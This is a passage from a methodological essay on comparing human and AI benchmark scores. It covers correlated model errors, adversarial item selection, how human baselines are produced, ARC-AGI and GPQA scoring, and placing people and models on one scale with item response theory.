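There is plenty of evidence that models make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In a larger set of 349 models, it was also higher between models with the same architecture. This fits the extra penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models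 built on the same base as the adversary. However, the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. How far a selection effect spreads to other models depends on whether they fail the same items.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If errors on test items follow the same pattern, choosing items that one company's model gets wrong will also lower the scores of other companies' models, and it will lower them more than people's scores. Ten models scoring below people on such a test would then be much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

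It is less clear how much it matters whether models belong to the same family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each item had correlations of about 0.65 by the more robust measures, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), by contrast, argues that a single model's errors reflect both an item's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses, so they are unlikely to carry over to other models. Both can be right about part of a test, because some items may be hard for almost any model of the period while others exploit one model's quirks and trouble mainly that model and perhaps its close relatives.

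Selecting against several models removes many of the failures specific to one model and leaves the shared ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A test maker who kept only the questions that all 15 failed would have 1.6% of the pool left. The failing models also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the remaining questions would probably be hard for a sixteenth model too, or have a wrong official answer.

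The effect has to shrink as models improve. A later model that gets 98% of the 1,000-item pool right has only 20 failures. Even if all 20 were among the 100 items the adversary failed, the model would still score 80% on those 100. A human lead that depends on selection can therefore disappear quickly, and part of the rise in model scores will then come from selection having less effect.

### Bowman's argument against absolute scores

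Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, turned the remark by Bowman and Dahl about a test made of a model's own errors into an argument that scores on such tests do not measure ability at all. It has five steps:

1. An adversarial test consists of items that a particular system fails.
2. If a system makes any errors at all, someone can build such a test for it, and it will score zero.
3. Systems similar enough to that one will also score very low, whatever their ability.
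4. People make errors too. Even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority on a matter of judgment, and the marking will count this as an error. Someone could therefore build a test on which that person scores zero.
5. If a method can give 0% to a competent person, then a score of 0% from that method is no evidence of incompetence.

Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". In the table of 1,000 items, which illustrates the fourth step, the person scores 80% on the pool and 0% on the 200 items chosen because they got them wrong.

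The conclusion clearly holds for the adversary model, because the selection fixes its score in advance. "Meaningless" is too strong for models that are unlike the adversary. A model of this kind that correctly answers 95% of the items the adversary failed can do most of what the adversary could not, although it may still fail items that the adversary found easy. Bowman's argument is also weaker for AFLite, which filters items with simple classifiers and so doesn't force any model's score to zero. He says AFLite can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

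The argument still applies when a human baseline is added, because the test maker selected items against the model and not against the person. In the slides for a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman still recommends collecting model failures to study how models behave. He also thinks the method is promising for producing training data and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but he objects to using the collected failures as a standard test.

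### What a large human lead does show

A large gap on the kept items is some evidence that the model has a real weakness. If people get 95% of those items right and the model gets none, people would have avoided 95% of the model's failures. That makes it unlikely that many of the items are impossible or have wrong official answers. If the model still fails when it answers again, bad luck doesn't explain the gap either.

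The gap does not show how common these failures are, because the scores on the kept items would be the same whether 60 failures came from a pool of 1,000 items or a million. The gap also doesn't show that people are better overall. In the example, the person passes 60% of the items the model fails, but the model passes 80% of the items the person fails.

The gap also doesn't show what kind of item the model is bad at. Bowman criticises Talmor and colleagues (2020), who cited the results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. A test made of items the model failed may contain many sentences with negation, but that doesn't show how often the model gets such sentences right in general. Measuring that requires a sample of sentences with negation chosen without looking at the model's answers.

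For some purposes, showing that a failure exists is enough. If a medical system repeatedly recommends a fatal dose in one situation, its developers need to fix it, however well it does elsewhere. The human baseline adds little here, because the dose would be unacceptable even if some doctors made the same mistake.

### Underclaiming

Bowman's wider concern was underclaiming, his term for describing AI systems as less capable than they are. Its sources include misread adversarial tests and outdated results. In 2017, Jia and Liang fooled the best reading-comprehension systems of the time by adding distracting sentences to passages. The strongest system they tested scored 39 out of 100 on one version of their test. By 2019 a newer model had reached 69, yet researchers kept citing the original result as if it described current systems. Bowman also checked ten randomly chosen analysis papers from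 a 2021 conference, and none examined a model released after summer 2019.

He argues that underclaiming does three kinds of harm. First, researchers waste time on problems that no longer exist and lose credibility with funders and journalists. Second, they lose influence over companies that use AI. Some researchers may hope that stressing a system's failures will discourage people from using it, but a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Third, misleadingly low scores encourage complacency and leave governments and researchers poorly prepared. If AI systems could become dangerous as they grow more capable, both groups need to notice the progress early.

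Bowman's arguments are about how people are likely to react, and he offers no measurements of the harm itself. He also accepts that exaggerated claims for AI are a serious problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media. But his concern about low scores still applies. The experts who re-marked six physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or marking mistakes in all six. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on one of them was 32%, but it averaged over 87% on the questions the experts kept after checking. That second figure comes from a selected subset too, and nobody has measured a corrected score on the full test. However, the researchers note that the model had solved many of the excluded questions correctly and lost marks only because the official solution was wrong.

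Bowman proposes that anyone who reports that a model failed a test should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test makers set out to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to keep a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures.

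## How the human score is produced

Before anyone sees an item, researchers decide whom to recruit, how much time and pay to offer, which tools to allow, and how to combine many people's answers into one number. These choices can change the human score by more than the gap between people and a model. The examples in the last section didn't account for this, because they treated the person's answers as fixed.

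### Who answers, and under what conditions

TruthfulQA's human score came from one participant with internet access. Other baselines are produced very differently, and the method can vary even within a single paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual reasoning system on several sets of games and puzzles, uses a different kind of human reference for each. One collection of games uses the median score of online participants who had two minutes per game. BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, uses 16 adults with university degrees. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions, uses members of the public who finished the level in question. Elsewhere the reference is a single novice player. A model could be above human level by one of these standards and below it by another.

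Most papers give readers too little detail to judge such differences. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering (answering questions about images). Only 49 of the papers included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can reconstruct them from the papers.

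To find out how much the conditions matter, the researchers took 96 items from each of ten such tests and cut every item down to two answer options. They showed the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as the participant wanted. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. A hundred people recruited online produced these scores:

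| Time with the image | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models the researchers also ran on the same items, 13 beat people who had glimpsed the image, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and could take their time. So seven models went from above to below human level because of a detail that hardly any of the 101 papers reported. The answer format also affected human accuracy, which fell by 16 to 21 points when another group of participants answered some of the items with all their original options.

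Kang and colleagues then compared their results with published human scores. For Winoground, which tests whether people and models can match captions to pictures, the published score was 89.5%, close to the 87.5% in their best condition. For V*, which asks about small details in large images, the published score was 99%, but their best condition gave 61%, even though participants could guess between two options, which should have made the items easier. The most likely reason for the gap is that participants saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in.

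Pay and exclusions also affect the score. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers paid members of the public $115–140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a few participants abandoned hard games quickly to try more easy ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. The organisers excluded those sessions from the analysis. Excluding them was reasonable, but it probably raised the human success rate, and runs in which a model gives up too early are still counted.

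### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone approaches these differences by distinguishing performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Linguists have long made this distinction, because a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that a gap in performance is good evidence of a gap in competence only when the test constrains humans and machines in comparable ways.

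He suggests three remedies. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. Work on image classifiers illustrates the second. Some classifiers confidently label a picture as a familiar object when people see a meaningless pattern. The classifier has to choose a name from a fixed list and cannot answer "a pattern that looks a bit like this object", so its label may not reflect a deep difference in perception. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked which one the machine had picked, the participants chose correctly much more often than chance.

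By this reasoning, the 61% on V* is a poor measure of people's competence, since many of them could presumably have answered correctly with a magnifying tool. Models can score below their competence for similar reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, normally makes a model rely on the notes it chooses to carry forward through a game, and GPT-6 Astra's best score this way was 62.7%. When the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves, the score rose to 99.9%. Human players remember their earlier thoughts without special software, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

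Software built around a model can also make the whole system look more competent than the model itself. A team at Duke University built such software for ARC-AGI-3. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gain to strategies that the software's designers had worked out in advance. The test is supposed to measure how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game, and those strategies replaced that learning.

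### Averages, votes and the best of several people

Suppose five people answer each item, and each has a probability *p* of getting it right, independently of the others. Researchers can report the average person's score, the score of a majority vote, or the share of items that at least one person solved. The last two are

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}, \qquad P(\text{at least one right}) = 1 - (1-p)^5$$

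In each row of the next table, the average person scores 70%, but the items vary in difficulty in different ways.

| Chance of a right answer | Average person | Majority of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 90% on half the items, 50% on the rest | 70% | 75% | 98% |
| 85% on four-fifths of the items, 10% on the rest | 70% | 78% | 88% |

A model that scores 80% would be above human level in the first column, above it in two of the three rows by majority vote, and below it everywhere in the last column. A majority vote raises the human score on items that most people get right and lowers it on items that most people get wrong. The share of items solved by at least one person can only rise as more people take part, so it depends partly on how many people are tested.

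Results from ARC-AGI-1 show how large these differences are. Each task in this 2019 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. On the public evaluation tasks, *H-ARC* (2024) estimated average human accuracy at 47.8% on the first attempt and 64.2% after three attempts. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one participant found the solution. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the *H-ARC* study, two people had tried the test's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%.

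In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with limited computing power, well above the average participant and well below the two early testers. The comparison is rough because the three scores come from different sets of tasks. But a reader who saw only one of the human scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how o3 compared with the other group.

### What developers disclose

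AI developers also use human scores in safety tests, for example to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They may rule out a danger because the model scores below human experts, so an inflated human score could lead them to dismiss a real risk.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers report the results of chemical and biological tests. If a report uses a human baseline, the checklist asks for three things:

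- who the people were and how the testers recruited them;
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the testers elicited their performance.

If a report has no human baseline, it should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor baseline. The summary checklist also has no question about how the test makers chose their items or whether they dropped any because a model had passed them.

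In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports available, so reports from other companies would probably have done worse.

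Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the report's six tests, the model outscored the experts on three and possibly matched them on the other three. That result is much more alarming to a reader worried about biological weapons than a modest gain over the previous model.

Even this repaired comparison is flawed, as the researchers disclose, because on the Virology Capabilities Test the experts had to pick out every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose one correct option. The easier format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the easier format, but 44% and 35% in the harder one.

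### Keeping items because people solve them

Many test makers also select items based on human answers. Suppose someone keeps only the 800 items that the person got right from the last section's pool of 1,000, where the model scored 90% and the person 80%. The person now scores 100% and the model 92.5%, because it got 740 of those 800 right. This reverses the ranking, even though nobody used the model's answers to choose the items. Two-sided selection adds the effect of choosing items that a model fails.

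*Humanity's First Exam* is one of the few papers that report the human score both before and after selection. It kept only prompts on which at least one of five models had made an error in four attempts. It then required three of four raters to solve each prompt and applied a quality check. These two steps reduced the set from 315 prompts to 136, and the raters' accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8%. The three-of-four rule accounts for the whole increase, because accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 prompts that passed it.

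Some of that increase is luck, because the same raters' answers decided which prompts stayed and supplied the final score. The Beta curves from the last section give a rough estimate of how much. If the raters' chances of solving a prompt follow a Beta(4, 1) distribution, they should average 80%, with all four raters solving 50% of the prompts and exactly three solving 29%. This closely matches the real figures of 80.3%, 50.5% and 29.2%. Under this assumption, new raters would solve about 85% of the prompts that passed the rule. The quality check may then have raised that figure by removing ambiguous prompts.

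Other tests include only items that people agree on. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of what people can infer from pictures and videos at a glance, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,466 tasks and kept 522. Each task had to pass three successive reviews, and all the reviewers had to agree on the answer. Twenty annotators scored 93.1% on the final test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The paper describes no screening against models, so adversarial selection is unlikely to have caused this 40-point gap. The reviews did raise the human score by removing tasks that people might have answered differently. The score therefore doesn't show that people understand 93% of what such scenes imply, but the gap is still good evidence that the model misses things that are obvious to people.

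*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, also screens the human-approved items and removes those that are too easy for models. The paper acknowledges that the final set depends on the models used for screening, but does not name them. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the tested models the selection disadvantaged.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes its two later tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, as fully solvable by people. For ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid puzzles as the first test, this means that every task was solved by at least two of the two to ten members of the public who attempted it. Chollet and colleagues also report, less prominently, that participants succeeded in 66% of their attempts at individual puzzles, or 75% when every task counts equally. Across all candidate tasks, including those left out of the final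 test, the success rate was 62%, so selection mainly guaranteed that no task was impossible and does not seem to have raised the average by much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 95.0%. This is far above the average participant's score but below the 100% that people achieved collectively.

The rule for ARC-AGI-3 was similar. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. If each person has a chance *p* of finishing, the game qualifies with probability

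$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10p(1-p)^9$$

A game that one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of passing, and a game that only one in ten can finish has a 26% chance. Developers could revise games that failed and try again. A test that meets this standard may therefore include games that most people cannot finish.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, which the organisers made easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

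Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves they need compared with people. For each level the score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%, where *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. Anyone who got stuck has no effect on *h*. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player and switched to the median because one lucky run could set the standard for everyone. To score 100%, a player has to complete practically every level of every game at about the pace of a typical finisher. The average participant would score much lower, since most attempts at even the easier public games ended before the last level.

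GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore understates its advantage over an ordinary first-time player. ARC Prize also found that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer moves than the human reference on 96% of levels. But the scoring rule exaggerates how sudden the improvement was. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, but a player who completed every level with five times as many moves as the human reference would score only 4%.

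### Items chosen because people fail them

Some test makers instead keep items that are hard for people. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in 2023. David Rein and colleagues, who created it, wanted questions that only a specialist could answer. Two experts in the right field checked each question, and then three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average. Researchers today mostly use the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. With some exceptions, both experts had to get a Diamond question right and most of the non-experts had to get it wrong.

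This selection is two-sided because it depends on the answers of both experts and non-experts. Experts scored about 65% and non-experts 34% on the larger set of 546 questions, compared with about 81% and 22% on Diamond. Selection therefore nearly doubled the gap, from 31 to 59 points. The questions have four options, so random guessing would be expected to score 25%, which is higher than the Diamond score of highly educated non-experts with full web access.

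A model's lead over non-experts on Diamond is therefore open to the same doubt as a human lead on items that a model failed. OpenAI reports a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 74 points above the non-experts' score. Part of that margin exists only because Rein and colleagues removed questions that the non-experts could answer. The margin would be smaller on a set chosen without regard to the non-experts' answers, though a model this accurate would still be well ahead.

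The comparison with experts is biased the other way, because the same procedure favoured questions that the experts got right. In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%, 11 points lower than the original group. Some drop is expected from regression to the mean, although the new experts may also have been less closely matched to the questions. Current models score higher than both groups despite this bias.

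QuALITY, which Richard Pang and colleagues released in 2021, selects questions by how much time readers have instead of by their expertise. It contains multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. To find questions that require reading the whole text, the researchers gave one group of people only 45 seconds to search it for an answer. About half of the questions form the "hard" subset, which most of these people got wrong but readers with more time could answer.

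People without a time limit scored about 89% on the hard subset. Hurried readers score below 50% by construction, because the researchers picked questions on which hurrying fails. A model that scored 60% would beat the hurried readers and trail the unhurried ones by about 29 points. Beating the hurried readers would be almost no evidence of reading ability. The comparison with unhurried readers would be a much better guide, although it slightly favours people because the researchers also required unhurried readers to agree with the answer.

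### When a later model passes the baseline

Test makers select items against the models of their day, and later models then pass the human score on some of those tests. This result is easier to interpret than a score below human level. Let *f* be the share of the pool that the test maker kept, and let *G* be the model's score minus the human score. Then

$$G_{\text{pool}} = f \, G_{\text{kept}} + (1-f) \, G_{\text{dropped}}$$

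As the last section showed, a model that scores below people on the kept items may still outscore them on the whole pool. But if a later model outscores people on the kept items and can still do nearly everything its predecessor could, it will usually match or outscore them on the dropped items too. In the pool of 1,000 items, the person scored 60% on the 100 items that the first model failed. If a new model scores 65% on those items, it would have to fail more than 165 of the 900 items its predecessor got right to score below the person on the whole pool.

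Success on items selected against earlier models is therefore stronger evidence than the same success on ordinary items, if new models keep the abilities of earlier ones. A test maker can check whether they do by giving the new models a sample of the dropped items.

Sixteen of the 18 models tested on *Humanity's First Exam* came out after prompt collection ended. The best five answered 96–98% of prompts correctly, compared with 90.8% for the human raters, even though both the human and the model side of the selection favoured people. The screening against models was mild, since a prompt qualified if a single model made a single error, and people answered only the original prompts, while models also answered variants. Neither point seems large enough to undo the models' lead in average accuracy.

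*Humanity's First Exam*, however, focuses mainly on consistency. It groups each original prompt with three close variants, and on average the top five models answered all four prompts correctly on all four attempts only 86% of the time. Nobody asked the raters to solve four versions of the same puzzle four times each, so there is no human score to compare with that figure.

Passing a human baseline means less when the baseline is uncertain. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. The human score of 83.7% is the average of nine people, and the page lists Claude Fable at 81.9%. A newer version, Claude Fable 5.1, has since reached 86.6%, according to the software vendor Tabbit. If the nine participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have a margin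 of error of about 8 points either way. Chance could then explain both the 1.8-point human lead and the newer model's 2.9-point lead. The results show that models have improved, but not that they were worse than people in general before or are better now.

A later model may also have trained on similar puzzles. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The human participants had not seen any of the puzzles before, so part of a model's lead on ARC-AGI-2 may come from preparation they did not have. For this reason, ARC Prize designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones.

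## Placing people and models on one scale with item response theory

All the comparisons so far use percentages, which depend on the items as well as on who answers them. Examiners face this problem when candidates sit different versions of an exam, because 60% on a hard version may require more ability than 80% on an easy one. Many examiners use *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer based on the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. If IRT could place people and AI models on one scale, a test maker's decision to keep only hard items would matter much less.

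### Ability and difficulty

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Each test-taker has an *ability* θ and each item has a *difficulty* b on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty, measured in *logits*, into the probability of a correct answer. That probability is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one logit higher. Suppose a person has an ability of 1 and a model has an ability of 0.

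| Difficulty of the items (b) | Person (θ = 1) | Model (θ = 0) | Gap in points | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 1 |

The percentages change from row to row, but anyone who knows the item difficulties can recover the same abilities from every row. A score of 73% on items of difficulty 0 puts a person one logit above the items, so θ = 1. A score of 27% on items of difficulty 2 puts the person one logit below them, which also gives θ = 1. Choosing hard items therefore doesn't distort the ability estimates, provided each item is equally hard for everyone.

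On that condition, even adversarial selection is mostly harmless. The items an adversary model failed are harder on average, but another test-taker's chance of answering each one correctly is still σ(θ − b). That test-taker's ability estimate stays correct as long as the difficulties come from answers that weren't used to select the items. Only the adversary has to answer again, because the selection guaranteed it a score of zero, which corresponds to no finite ability.

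Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates both from a table of who answered which items correctly. It searches for the values that make those answers most likely. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Researchers often set zero at the average ability of some group. If that group is a sample of people whose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model with θ = 1 has higher ability than about 84% of them.

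### Discrimination, precision and guessing

Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each item a *discrimination* a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. If a is negative, better test-takers do worse on the item, which often means the official answer is wrong.

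Right answers on items with high discrimination count for more in the ability estimate. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They scored models by the probability each assigned to the correct option. In government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of derivatives of Mistral models.

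The item weights depend on who took the test. If most of the test-takers are models, the items that best separate models will also count most towards a person's estimated ability, whether or not those items separate people.

Hard items can also make the estimates less precise. The information that an item adds about a test-taker is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items of discrimination 1 that match the test-taker's ability, the standard error is 0.2 logits. If the items are all three logits too hard, it is 0.47, and the test would need about 550 of them to be as precise as before. A test on which every model scores near zero therefore says little about how far below people the models are.

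Neither formula allows for guessing. A common extension for multiple-choice tests adds a floor c, the chance that someone with very low ability still gets the item right:

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The floor matters most on hard items. On four-option items of difficulty 3, a test-taker of ability 0 would score about 29%, almost entirely by guessing. An analyst who knew the difficulties but left out the floor would estimate that test-taker's ability at 2.1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) shows that a floor also appears, for a different reason, when people may use AI during a test. A human baseline would have the same problem if participants secretly consulted a chatbot.

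### Assumptions behind a single scale

The most important assumption for a human baseline is that every item has the same difficulty and discrimination for people as for models. AdvScore and CAIMIRA, the two studies below that put people and models on one scale, both build this assumption into their formulas.

Using a single θ also assumes that the test measures a single ability. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for MMLU by looking for patterns in the items that models got right. In high school psychology, one pattern accounted for 64% of the variation and was almost 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest pattern accounted for 26%, and the second was more than half its size. A single ability score therefore summarises the psychology results fairly well but leaves out much of what distinguishes models in algebra.

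Safety tests are even more varied. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight of them, including TruthfulQA, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). One underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. The factor that TruthfulQA measures was almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse harmful requests. If someone pooled all these items to report a single gap between people and models, the result would depend on how many items of each kind the pool contained.

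The formulas also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, a test-taker's answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail even for language models that keep no memory between questions. For example, five questions about the same obscure treaty are closer to one item than to five, because a model that has never read about the treaty will probably fail them all.

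### What is a population of models?

Item response theory was developed around exams that thousands of people take. AI tests often have thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models to answer them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that such data often fall outside the conditions the standard methods were designed for. Adding items doesn't make up for having few models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty about each item shrank with the square root of the number of test-takers, while extra items made only the ability estimates more precise.

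Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that results can be unstable even with 192 models, a large sample for this field. They split the models randomly into two halves, estimated each item's discrimination in both, and picked the 25 items with the highest values in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one test of harmful requests and 38% on another. This is regression to the mean again: an item can look very discriminating because it happened to split a small group neatly. When the researchers added a prior assumption that extreme values are rare, the items kept 68% and 76%.

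A researcher who has too few models could run each one many times and count every run as a test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu object that repetition reduces the noise in a model's answers but doesn't create new independent test-takers. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If n test-takers come in clusters of m, and answers within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

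$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Four models with 25 runs each look like 100 test-takers. If the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.9, they are worth between four and five, and standard errors based on 100 would be almost five times too small.

In one published analysis of this kind, a medical ethics study described by Takayama and Shimizu, Ebara and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with three physicians on 50 branching clinical scenarios. They treated repeated runs of the models as simulated respondents. The results show how those four models and three physicians answered, but they are weak evidence about physicians or models in general.

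Using different models helps less than it seems to, because some of them are related. In the sample of 192, 36 came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Takayama and Shimizu had 6,544 entries from public leaderboards, but they warn that these do not represent 6,544 independently developed model families. By the same formula, if the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of just 0.1 after allowing for ability and difficulty, no number of models would give more information than ten independent ones. Adding models beyond that point gives a more precise estimate of how hard the items are for *models of this kind*, which can differ from how hard they are for people.

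There is also no obvious population for these models to represent. A survey can draw a random sample of adults, but a list of models depends on what companies release, what hobbyists upload and what researchers can afford to run, and it changes every month. If the list included a hundred fine-tuned copies of one model, that model's weaknesses would look like properties of the items.

Researchers can still report how one model compares with another on a particular test. The item difficulties and discriminations are less certain, and statements about "the average model" depend heavily on who compiled the list of models. On MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. These items did not separate the models in the sample at all, though some may separate people well.

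### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, used the two-parameter model to measure whether a test is still harder for models than for people. They fitted it to the answers of both groups together, so each item has one discrimination and one difficulty. They then took the people with above-average ability among the people and the models with above-average ability among the models, and averaged the abilities within each group to get θ_H and θ_M. For item j, the *margin* is the difference between the two groups' predicted chances of success:

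$$\mu_j = \sigma(a_j(\theta_H - b_j)) - \sigma(a_j(\theta_M - b_j))$$

Two adjustments turn the margin into an AdvScore:

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1 + \delta_j}\,(1 + \kappa_j)$$

The discount δ is meant to penalise ambiguous questions on which experts disagree. It measures how much the predicted chances of success vary among people whose ability is at least one standard deviation above the human average. The bonus κ rewards items that are informative about ability. Sung and colleagues set κ = 1 − e^(−T), where T is the total area under the item's information curve. A test's AdvScore is the average over its items.

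The bonus κ is the discrimination a on another scale. The slope of the success curve is aP(1 − P), so the information, a²P(1 − P), is a times the slope. P rises from 0 to 1 as ability goes from very low to very high, so the area under the information curve is exactly a, and κ = 1 − e^(−a).

The discount can miss real disagreement because it uses predicted chances of a correct answer. Two experts with the same estimated ability always count as agreeing, even if one answered correctly and the other didn't. Sung and colleagues give the ambiguous question "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are right answers, and expect its discrimination to be close to zero. If so, every expert has a predicted chance of about 50% and the discount disappears. The question still gets a low AdvScore, but only because its margin is also close to zero.

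They calculated the score for four tests that people had built in different ways to be hard for models. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, which expert writers composed while watching several models try to answer them. TrickMe contains quiz questions that people also wrote against models. FM2 consists of claims to judge true or false, and Bamboogle asks general-knowledge questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area.

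| Test | Margin (μ) | Expert disagreement (δ) | Information (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
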